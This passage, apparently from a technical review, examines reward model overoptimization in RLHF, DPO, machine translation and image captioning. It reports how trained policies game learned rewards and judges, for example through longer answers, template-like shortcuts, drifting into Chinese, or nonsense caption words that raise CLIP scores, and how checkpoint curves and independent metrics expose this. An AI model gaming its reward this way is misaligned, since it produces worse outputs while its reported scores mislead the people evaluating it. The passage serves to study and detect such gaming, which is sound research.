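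The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors are concentrated in the answers that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy can learn that length is good in general. The policy will then write answers longer than any the proxy was trained on, at lengths where writing more no longer helps.

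A proxy can be gamed even if it is wrong about only a few answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made a proxy that agreed with the true reward except near the top of the scale, where they reversed the order. In the mildest version, they reversed only the top 5%. A random summary falls in that region 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 50 under the proxy falls there 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). The proxy would look excellent in a test on random summaries, even though nearly every summary chosen this way would come from the region where it was wrong.

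Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse but are not its only cause. In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The gold score could rise and then fall even with clean labels, and the effect was stronger with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons.

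With an imperfect reward, the gold score often rises and then falls, but not always. In some runs it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat at first and recovered at large *n*.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a later peak. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size, with only β shrinking as size increased. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because the peak depends exponentially on 1/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

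More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times gave none.

Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how much optimization it can withstand, but more recent evidence points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges that read two stories and pick the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with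 the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result.

The effect of policy size is unclear. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked much earlier when trained with reasoning judges. The gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, that of a 4-billion one around step 320, and those of two smaller policies around step 460, near the end of the run. With verdict-only judges, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. The studies may disagree partly because the first measured distance in KL and the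 second in training steps.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. A strong penalty can also stop a policy too soon. When Raychev and colleagues weakened theirs by a factor of 50, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is computed from head-to-head wins. The policies under the stronger penalty had probably stopped while their gold ratings were still rising.

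KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs, as the Reddit team did, moves the peak outward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the labels so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

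### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, β log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ], where β is now the strength of the KL constraint. Training raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO might be expected to avoid overoptimization because there is no separate reward model to exploit.

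In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods. They used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 was the gold evaluator and compared the models' summaries with the references. The rate at which it preferred the models' summaries rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Under loose constraints, the policies performed best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest, when trained with one of the related methods (IPO), hardly got worse.

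The cause is that the training objective does not fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is equally low for a policy that gives each of them half the probability and for one that gives nearly all of it to C, which nobody has rated.

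Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

The formulas describe a curve after someone has measured it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

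σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } )

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, *K* the KL budget in nats, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first term in the minimum is the limit from moving *K* nats, which improves the reward about as much as choosing the best of e^*K* samples. The best of *m* draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, so this limit is σ√(2*K*). The second term is the limit from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. In the simplified model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so even if they are used perfectly, they can only identify the best of those 2*pM*.

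With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the two limits meet at log 2,001, or 7.6 nats. Up to that point, more optimization can use information from the labels to improve the answers. The learned reward may keep rising after that, but the labels contain no more information that could improve the answers, so further gains are suspect. Ten times as many comparisons would move this point only to 9.9 nats and increase the largest possible gain by only 14%.

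Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score over values of *n* up to 8,192. With the smallest proxies and clean labels, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a line in *M* itself. A line in log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. When about a third of the labels were wrong, the fit was somewhat looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%.

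The budget is only a rough guide, partly because nobody can measure *p* directly. The Reddit project had about 65,000 comparisons, so with *p* at its maximum of 1 the budget would be 11.8 nats. Its two main policies had moved 14 and 18 nats, yet people preferred their summaries to the references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the gain, not how far a policy may move. Reinforcement learning also increases KL through changes that don't affect quality, and Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a related way of reweighting samples. Exceeding the budget by a few nats is a reason to evaluate the policy again. The garbled Reddit policy, at 250 nats, had exceeded it about twentyfold.

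### Testing several strengths of optimization

In the worked example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score is 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and again at 9 nats, so a perfect judge would give best-of-6 and best-of-22,000 the same score. A single evaluation at the end of training cannot distinguish best-of-6, which could improve with more optimization, from best-of-22,000, which has already lost a quarter of the best possible gain.

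Evaluating several checkpoints can show whether a policy is really improving or gaming its reward. Gaming should do more damage as optimization gets stronger, so an independent evaluator's score should start to fall while the learned reward rises. If the policy is really improving, that score should continue to rise or level off. For best-of-*n*, the same test needs only a few values of *n*.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to answer medical questions. A language model supplied the reward by grading the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger model from another company both graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed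 to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further after its peak, by about 22 points.

Comparing policies only at the end of a run can reverse their ranking. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Comparing the final checkpoints makes the off-the-shelf judge look better, although the specially trained judge had produced a much better policy earlier in the run.

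The test also removes constant evaluator error. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that always scores too high by the same amount shifts the whole curve but can't make it bend. Errors that change with the policy are more dangerous. If answers grow longer during training and the judge gives long answers higher scores, its scores may keep rising after quality has started to fall. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers had changed. Both checks suggested template-like shortcuts.

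### Errors in the gold model

A gold model defines the true reward only within the simulation. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was about potholes and the damage they do to vehicles, yet its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may share errors, in which case a gold model would miss some of the gaming that people would notice.

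Raychev and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. Their gold judge was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line. When a different, much larger judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it picked the supposedly better kind in 42 of 80 cases, hardly more than chance.

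Like the judges, the constants α and β don't carry over from one project to another. They change with the reward model, the data and the method, so a peak at 10 nats in one project is weak evidence of where the peak will fall in another.

These curves also track a gold score, not a reference metric. They show that true quality can fall while the learned reward rises, but not how ROUGE or BLEU would have changed. We therefore can't use them to estimate how likely a reference score is to fall when a model surpasses its labels, or when it games the reward. Estimating those probabilities requires cases where someone measured the reference score and true quality on the same outputs.

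## Translations with lower BLEU, some better and some not

Several machine translation studies measured BLEU and also asked people to judge the same systems. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) changed the references used to tune a system. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) trained models to score higher on a learned metric. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on professional translators' ratings. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) left the model unchanged and used a learned metric to choose among its outputs.

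| Change | Languages | BLEU | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on rewritten references (Freitag and colleagues) | English–German | 45.0 → 39.8 | Quality rose from 4.27 to 4.72 out of 6 |
| Training on translators' ratings (Zhu and colleagues) | English–German | 25.7 → 24.6 | Ratings rose by 4.4% |
| Training on a learned metric (Shu and colleagues) | Japanese–English | 28.8 → 20.8 | Adequacy better in 26% of cases, worse in 29% |
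| Choosing outputs by a learned metric (Kovacs and colleagues) | Average of 14 pairs | 26.4 → 18.1 | No general improvement in the six pairs judged |

BLEU fell by 5 points in one case where the translations were clearly better, and by about 8 points in two cases with no clear improvement. Four results are too few to establish a threshold between good and bad falls, especially since the test sets differ and Kovacs and colleagues averaged BLEU over single sentences.

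### Rewriting the references

Professional translators often stay close to the word order and structure of the source sentence, producing a style known as translationese. A reference in this style shares more word sequences with a literal translation than with a natural one, so BLEU gives higher scores to systems that translate literally. To counter this, Freitag and colleagues used references that linguists had reworded as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

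Freitag and colleagues rebuilt the best English–German system from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, and measured the effect of each design decision with both ordinary BLEU and BLEU computed on the paraphrases. Two decisions each moved the two scores in opposite directions. One was back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary German text that nobody had translated into English. On sentences originally written in English, it lowered ordinary BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 but raised paraphrased BLEU from 12.6 to 13.1. The other was combining the predictions of four models, which raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered paraphrased BLEU from 13.6 to 13.3. They suspect that combining models favors common, average phrasing, because that is where the models' predictions agree.

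The system tuned on ordinary BLEU scored 45.0 on that metric and 13.4 on the paraphrases, while the one tuned on paraphrases scored 39.8 and 13.7. Selecting by ordinary BLEU alone would have discarded the paraphrase-tuned system, but human raters judged it better. Ten linguists rated translations of 1,000 sentences for overall quality and gave it an average of 4.72, against 4.27 for the other system. Another ten compared fluency without seeing the source text, and they preferred the paraphrase-tuned system 63.8% of the time and the other 27.2%.

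Developers can investigate any falling reference score the same way, by paraphrasing the references and checking whether the fall reverses. If the outputs have only moved away from the references' phrasing, they should score as well or better on the paraphrases, but if they have lost content, they should score worse on both the originals and the paraphrases. Scores on paraphrases are low because few word sequences match, so even the 0.3-point difference here was statistically significant.

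The test has two weaknesses. Freitag and colleagues had tuned one of the systems on paraphrased BLEU, which partly explains its higher score on that measure, so the linguists' ratings are the stronger evidence. Paraphrasing a reference also preserves its errors of meaning. If the original reference leaves out a clause, a faithful paraphrase will too, and a translation that includes the clause will still lose points.

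Chang and colleagues compared references written by strong and weak language models for instruction following, and found that BLEU's agreement with people also depends on who wrote the references. With references from five models, agreement reached 74.2%, close to that of a large reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and BLEU agreed with people only 69.5% of the time when using them. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look very different.

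### Training on learned preferences

Shu and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward, a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation by comparing it with a reference. The translation model generated ten candidates for each sentence. Training then raised the model's own score for the candidate with the highest BLEURT relative to its score for the one with the lowest.

Crowdworkers compared the new translations with those of the starting model on adequacy (whether the translation adds unrelated meaning) and coverage (how much of the original it keeps). Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

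| Into English from | BLEU | BLEURT | Adequacy better / worse | Coverage better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21% / 19% | 23% / 12% |
| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26% / 19% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26% / 29% | 22% / 20% |
| Romanian | 34.11 → 34.17 | 0.069 → 0.077 | not judged | not judged |

Coverage improved in all three languages, and Shu and colleagues conclude that the training did more than exploit the metric. The evidence is weak. They tested only 50 sentences per language, so the combined coverage result, 23% better and 17% worse, means about 35 translations improved and 26 got worse. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The BLEURT-trained model also beat the starting model on adequacy by a smaller margin (24% to 22%) than a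 model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did (26% to 16%).

The crowdworkers also judged translations mainly against the reference, since few could read the source language. BLEURT uses the reference too, so the reward and the judges could both miss an error in the reference.

The researchers then read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. This check is more direct, but it covers only large rises in BLEURT, so it doesn't show how often a fall in BLEU meant a better translation. They also found that changing one wrong surname to another could move the BLEURT score considerably. A policy could exploit scoring errors like this, and later work found models that had learned to produce absurd translations with high BLEURT scores.

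Zhu and colleagues had better evidence. For each source sentence, they collected the human reference and four translations from the model they wanted to improve. Two professional translators scored all five from 1 to 6. They scored the model's main output above the reference 21% of the time, even though the team had favored sentences that were difficult for the model.

Training used the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. For two translations, it modeled the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ as

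P = π(*y*₁)^*d* / ( π(*y*₁)^*d* + π(*y*₂)^*d* )

where π is the probability the policy gives each translation and *d* is the difference between their human scores. If the policy starts by giving both the same probability, the push toward the better one is proportional to *d*. A difference of 3 points therefore pushes fifteen times as hard as one of 0.2, and the policy does not learn to avoid a translation that is almost as good as the best.

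After preference training, BLEU on the 2022 WMT test set fell in two of the four translation directions, from 25.70 to 24.63 for English–German and from 20.61 to 20.44 for Chinese–English. Human ratings rose in all four, by between 3.7% and 5.7% with a margin of error of 1.7 points, and rose most for Chinese–English. Continued training on the human references for the same sentences lowered English–German BLEU almost as much, to 24.72, but people rated the preference-trained model's translations 2.5% higher than that model's.

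The choice of training examples can also cause a fall. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) used a learned metric to pick the best and worst of three translations, one each from the model itself, GPT-4 and a human. When the human reference scored lowest, training made the model less likely to produce it. For translations out of English, chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference, fell from 49.49 to 47.69. When the researchers removed the references from the candidates, chrF rose to 50.67, and the learned metric rose from 91.91 to 92.44, compared with 92.75 when the references were included. These automatic scores can't establish which version translated better, but most of the gain on the learned metric didn't require a lower chrF.

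### How minimum Bayes risk decoding works

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses one output from many samples without changing the model. Kovacs and colleagues used it with Gemini 1.0 Pro as follows:

1. Sample 128 translations of the same sentence.
2. Treat each sample both as a candidate and as a stand-in reference for the others.
3. Score every candidate against every stand-in with a metric, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons.
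4. Keep the candidate with the best average score.

In symbols, the chosen translation is the *y* that maximizes

(1/*n*) Σ *u*(*y*, *y*ⱼ)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the samples and *u* is the metric. The method assumes that the samples represent the range of plausible translations, so a candidate that resembles most of them carries the least risk of being far from the right one. This assumption can fail when several samples share a mistake. Suppose a message says that a parcel has not been shipped yet, and the model produces four translations with these (invented) similarities:

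| Candidate | to A | to B | to C | to D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "it has not shipped yet" | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| B: "it has not gone out yet" | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C: "it is not in stock yet" | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.9 | **0.67** |
| D: "the item is not in stock" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | – | 0.57 |

Candidate C wins because it agrees with D and also shares some wording with A and B. The calculation never uses the source sentence, so it can't show that C is wrong.

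In a very similar real example from the study, a customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" in Chinese. Decoding with the learned metric MetricX selected a translation in which the seller says the item isn't in stock. MetricX scored this translation 0.259 and the ordinary one 0.659, where lower is better. A human annotator gave the selected translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy and the ordinary one none.

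### Expert annotation of 400 passages per language pair

Kovacs and colleagues compared this method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Across 14 language pairs, choosing translations by MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656, while sentence BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Six of eight other neural metrics also improved. From these numbers alone, it looks as if the translations got better and BLEU failed to measure the improvement.

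The annotators worked on six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese to English. For each pair, they marked the errors in translations of 400 passages, and the same person scored every version of a given passage. The errors fell into three groups: fluency, accuracy, and other problems such as style, terminology and local conventions. Total scores ranged from 0 to 25, and lower was better.

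Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. Fluency tended to improve in languages with plenty of training data, but accuracy got worse in most pairs. In Chinese user reviews, for instance, the fluency penalty fell from 0.51 to 0.22 while the accuracy penalty rose from 1.23 to 2.36.

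An ensemble of metrics did better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each of a mixed set of neural and word-matching metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. The annotators rated these translations significantly better than greedy ones overall. The ensemble's choices had a sentence BLEU of 25.7, slightly below the greedy score. A likely reason for the improvement is that a bad translation can benefit from one metric's errors more easily than from the errors of many different metrics. In the shipping example, the out-of-stock translation scored below the greedy one on two other learned metrics.

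The annotators also rated the greedy translations above the human references in all six pairs. Kovacs and colleagues leave open whether the references were poor or Gemini had reached the level of the people who wrote them. This result does not prove that lower BLEU is harmless, even if matching the references is no longer a goal. The greedy translations were already better than the references, and choosing by MetricX then moved the outputs further from the references without improving the translations.

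### Why earlier raters preferred metric-chosen translations

Kovacs and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 and 2023 in which raters preferred translations chosen by a single metric to greedy translations. In two of these studies, raters still ranked the human references above the machine translations. The paper's main explanation for its different result is that ordinary machine translation has improved. When greedy translations were often clumsy, a metric could select a smoother sentence, and this benefit could outweigh the added errors of meaning. Gemini's greedy translations had few fluency errors to remove.

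The researchers also considered whether unfamiliar text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, had made the metrics less reliable, but found no clear effect of text type. Their main explanation remains a hypothesis because the studies also differed in their models and metrics. In their own study, only one person rated each translation.

A later experiment in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) fits the explanation. It used CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, for best-of-n selection. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 passages for each model size.

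| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The two strongest models gained the least. Tan and colleagues also compared the chosen translation with a single random sample, which is probably easier to beat than greedy output. Both differences could help explain why they found an improvement and Kovacs and colleagues did not. Only the largest model's chosen translations scored higher than the human references, which averaged 73.5, and the margin was too small to mean much with 50 passages.

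BLEU, averaged over six language pairs, rose until *n* was about 16 to 32 and then fell slightly. The annotators rated only the translations at *n* = 1 and *n* = 1,024, so their ratings don't show whether the Japanese translations were still improving while BLEU fell.

### Metrics from the same family

The usual precaution when optimizing one learned metric is to evaluate with another. In the study of MetricX decoding, most of the alternative metrics would have led to the wrong conclusion. Many of these metrics use similar networks trained on similar human ratings, so they tend to have the same errors.

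Counting metrics separately when they tend to move together can badly overstate the evidence. Suppose a rise in one metric is twice as likely after a real improvement as after gaming. Six independent rises would multiply the odds of improvement by 2⁶, or 64, but if the six metrics always move together, their rises multiply the odds only by 2.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured how selecting translations by one metric distorts related metrics. They first compared a 7-billion-parameter translation model with a 70-billion one, a difference that did not come from optimizing any metric. For more than 70% of English–Chinese passages, chrF and the learned metric COMET moved in the same direction. When they instead used COMET to choose among the small model's samples, agreement fell to about 63%, and COMET tended to rise even where chrF had not changed.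 Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

The problem also appeared in a public competition, WMT 2024, where a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. Pombal and colleagues checked how well different metrics reproduced the human ranking of this system against its strongest rivals. COMET scored 0.678, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other neural metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, scored slightly lower, at 0.648 and 0.652, so replacing COMET with a similar metric did not help. The chrF metric, which works very differently, scored only 0.456, so an evaluator has to be accurate as well as independent.

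The researchers instead tried to correct COMET. They trained a small model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using outputs that nobody had selected with COMET. Applying this model to the suspect system raised the agreement only to 0.685.

Tan and colleagues reproduced a reinforcement learning method that used a larger CometKiwi model as the reward for English–Chinese translation, and compared the results with ordinary models of the same sizes. BLEU was 7.5 points lower for the 3-billion-parameter model and 7.4 lower for the 7-billion one. XCOMET, a metric related to the reward, was also lower for the smaller model (69.8 against 70.9) but higher for the larger one (78.0 against 73.6). Because XCOMET probably shares some of the reward's errors, its decline is good evidence that training damaged the smaller model, but its rise is weak evidence that the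 larger one improved.

### When the fall in BLEU was right

Tan and colleagues also applied best-of-n to English–Icelandic translation, at which their models were much weaker. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, dropped considerably for every model except the largest. All the neural metrics rose steadily with *n*, including those that compared the output with a human reference.

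The researchers read the outputs and found that many had drifted into Chinese. In one example, about the oversight of jails, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 256 samples switched to Chinese partway through and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text conveyed much of the English passage, which may be why the metric scored it so highly, but it was useless to an Icelandic reader. The low BLEU score correctly indicated a failure, because a Chinese sentence shares almost no words with an Icelandic reference. An automatic language detector could have caught the same failure without references.

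## Image captions trained on an image-text similarity reward

In one image-captioning experiment, the reference metric fell both for a model that gamed its reward and for a model that wrote readable captions and may have improved. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used MS COCO, a standard collection of about 120,000 photos with five human captions each. These reference captions often name only the most prominent objects, so a model trained to match them leaves out the details that distinguish one photo from another. They therefore trained a captioner on a reward that compares the caption with the photo itself.

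### How CIDEr and CLIP-S score a caption

CIDEr, the usual reference metric for captions, counts shared n-grams as BLEU does but gives more weight to rare ones:

weight = count in the caption × log( number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram )

In a set of 5,000 images, CIDEr gives a word that appears in every image's references a weight of log 1 = 0, and a word like "zebra" that appears in the references of only 50 images a weight of log 100 = 4.6. The weights of a caption's n-grams form a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine between this vector and each reference's vector, which is 1 when the two have the same proportions and 0 when they share no n-grams, and averages over the references and over n-grams of one to four words. The standard version also limits the credit for repeated words and penalizes differences in length. Papers multiply the result by 1,000, and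 good captioners score above 100.

CLIP-S needs no references. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text, and training made the vectors similar for images and captions that belong together. The score is

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max( cos(image vector, caption vector), 0 )

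Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP-S in *CLIPScore* and found that it agreed with human judgments better than CIDEr did. They tested it on captions that nobody had optimized for CLIP-S.

### Three captions of the same street

Cho and colleagues first trained each captioner on the reference captions with supervised learning, then continued with reinforcement learning on different rewards, without a KL penalty.

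| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Right photo ranked first in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr as reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S as reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and grammar as reward | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |
| Reference captions | – | – | 29.5% |

For a photo of cyclists, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which is correct and close to the references. The CLIP-S model's caption mentions a restaurant and ends with "a blue advertisement outside a red brick building motion stance p". The words "motion" and "stance" also appear in its captions of elephants and of a man beside a train, so they probably raise CLIP-S for many photos. CLIP learned to match captions with images, and a caption can often be matched if it names the right things, even in broken sentences. The collapse in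 CIDEr correctly indicated a failure.

To fix the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a small network to CLIP's text encoder to estimate the probability *g* that a caption is grammatical, and changed the reward to 2 × CLIP-S + *g*. The resulting model described people "riding their bikes on the busy street with a blue sign". None of the five references mentions the sign, and they argue that details like this explain the lower CIDEr score.

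The paper's other main example is weaker. The model describes airplanes "parked on a wet airport terminal", and the paper presents "wet" as a detail that the CIDEr-trained model missed. But one of the references already mentions a "wet tarmac", and planes don't park on a terminal. The model also describes "a person walking on a bike". Its captions are readable and often more specific, but they contain new mistakes.

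The reference captions were also used to train the grammar network. They served as correct examples, and copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled served as incorrect ones. The reward can be computed for a new caption without references, but its standard for how a caption should read came from them. The rise in CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 is therefore not independent evidence that the captions improved.

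### A search test that ranked the worst text first

Cho and colleagues' evidence that generated captions surpassed the references came from a search test. They used each caption as a query and checked whether a retrieval model ranked the right photo first. It did so for 29.5% of the reference captions and 35.8% of the grammar model's. The model that wrote "motion stance p" scored highest, at 42.5%, so a higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a better caption.

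The retrieval model was also a CLIP model. It ranks photos by the cosine between their vectors and the caption's, which is the same kind of quantity that CLIP-S rewarded. Training had raised each caption's cosine with its own photo, so that photo moved up in the ranking. As with related metrics in translation, the retrieval model had the same errors as the reward. Some of the gain may still be real, because the broken caption mentions a brick building that the references leave out.

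People can do this test in place of CLIP. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner to help a retrieval model find the right image. Human annotators were then better at picking the target from similar candidates with its captions than with the human-written ones. This is much better evidence that a captioner can surpass its references, at least for identifying an image. But the model was different, so the result doesn't show that Cho and colleagues' captions would have passed.

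Cho and colleagues also collected new references that do not depend on CLIP. For each of 1,000 images, five annotators wrote detailed captions covering the background, the objects and the relations between them. Against these references, the grammar model had the highest CIDEr, at 19.3, compared with 13.5 for the supervised model and 12.8 for the CIDEr-trained one. The order reversed when the references became more detailed, much as it had with paraphrased references in translation.

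This is the best automatic evidence for the grammar model, but the broken captions also scored slightly higher than the CIDEr-trained ones, at 13.9. They did better on a second measure too, the share of words in the annotators' phrases that also appear in the caption. That measure does not penalize extra words, and the published code counts a word as present even if its letters occur only inside a longer word.

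### Ten annotators and 50 pairs

For the human study, ten annotators compared 50 pairs of captions, with ties allowed. One caption in each pair came from the grammar model and the other from either the CIDEr-trained or the supervised model. This makes 500 judgments per comparison. If *w* is the share of wins, *l* the share of losses and *n* the number of independent judgments, the standard error of the margin *w* − *l* is

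√( ( *w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)² ) / *n* )

| Grammar model against | Wins | Losses | Margin | Standard error, *n* = 500 | Standard error, *n* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-trained model | 51.0% | 30.8% | 20.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Supervised model | 49.0% | 41.8% | 7.2 | 4.2 | 13.4 |

The 500 judgments are not fully independent, since ten people judging the same pair will tend to agree. If they always agreed, the 500 judgments would amount to only 50 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same pair, the standard errors would be about 6.6 and 7.1 points. The margin over the CIDEr-trained model would then be three standard errors, and it would stay above two unless the correlation exceeded about 0.6. The margin over the supervised model is less than two standard errors even if all 500 judgments are independent.

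Only the first margin is reasonably secure, but the second matters more for interpreting the fall in CIDEr. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 71.0 during training, and the study doesn't clearly show that people preferred the resulting captions overall. They did prefer the new captions' descriptions of attributes (57.2% to 36.8%) and backgrounds (52.8% to 35.0%), but the two models were practically tied on relations between objects. The training probably added detail and had less effect on overall quality.

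The annotators didn't see the broken captions. They didn't see any reference captions either, so the study can't show that the model surpassed its labels.

### How later systems avoided the collapse

Two later systems from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia tried to keep the detail that CLIP rewards without the stray words. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, changed the reward. Their method, Self-Cap, has four steps:

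1. Train captioners on CLIP-S and on PAC-S, a variant of CLIP-S based on cleaner data, until they write degenerate captions.
2. Collect these captions for the training images.
3. Train CLIP further to match each image with its reference caption and not with the degenerate ones.
4. Use the new CLIP model as the reward for a fresh round of training.

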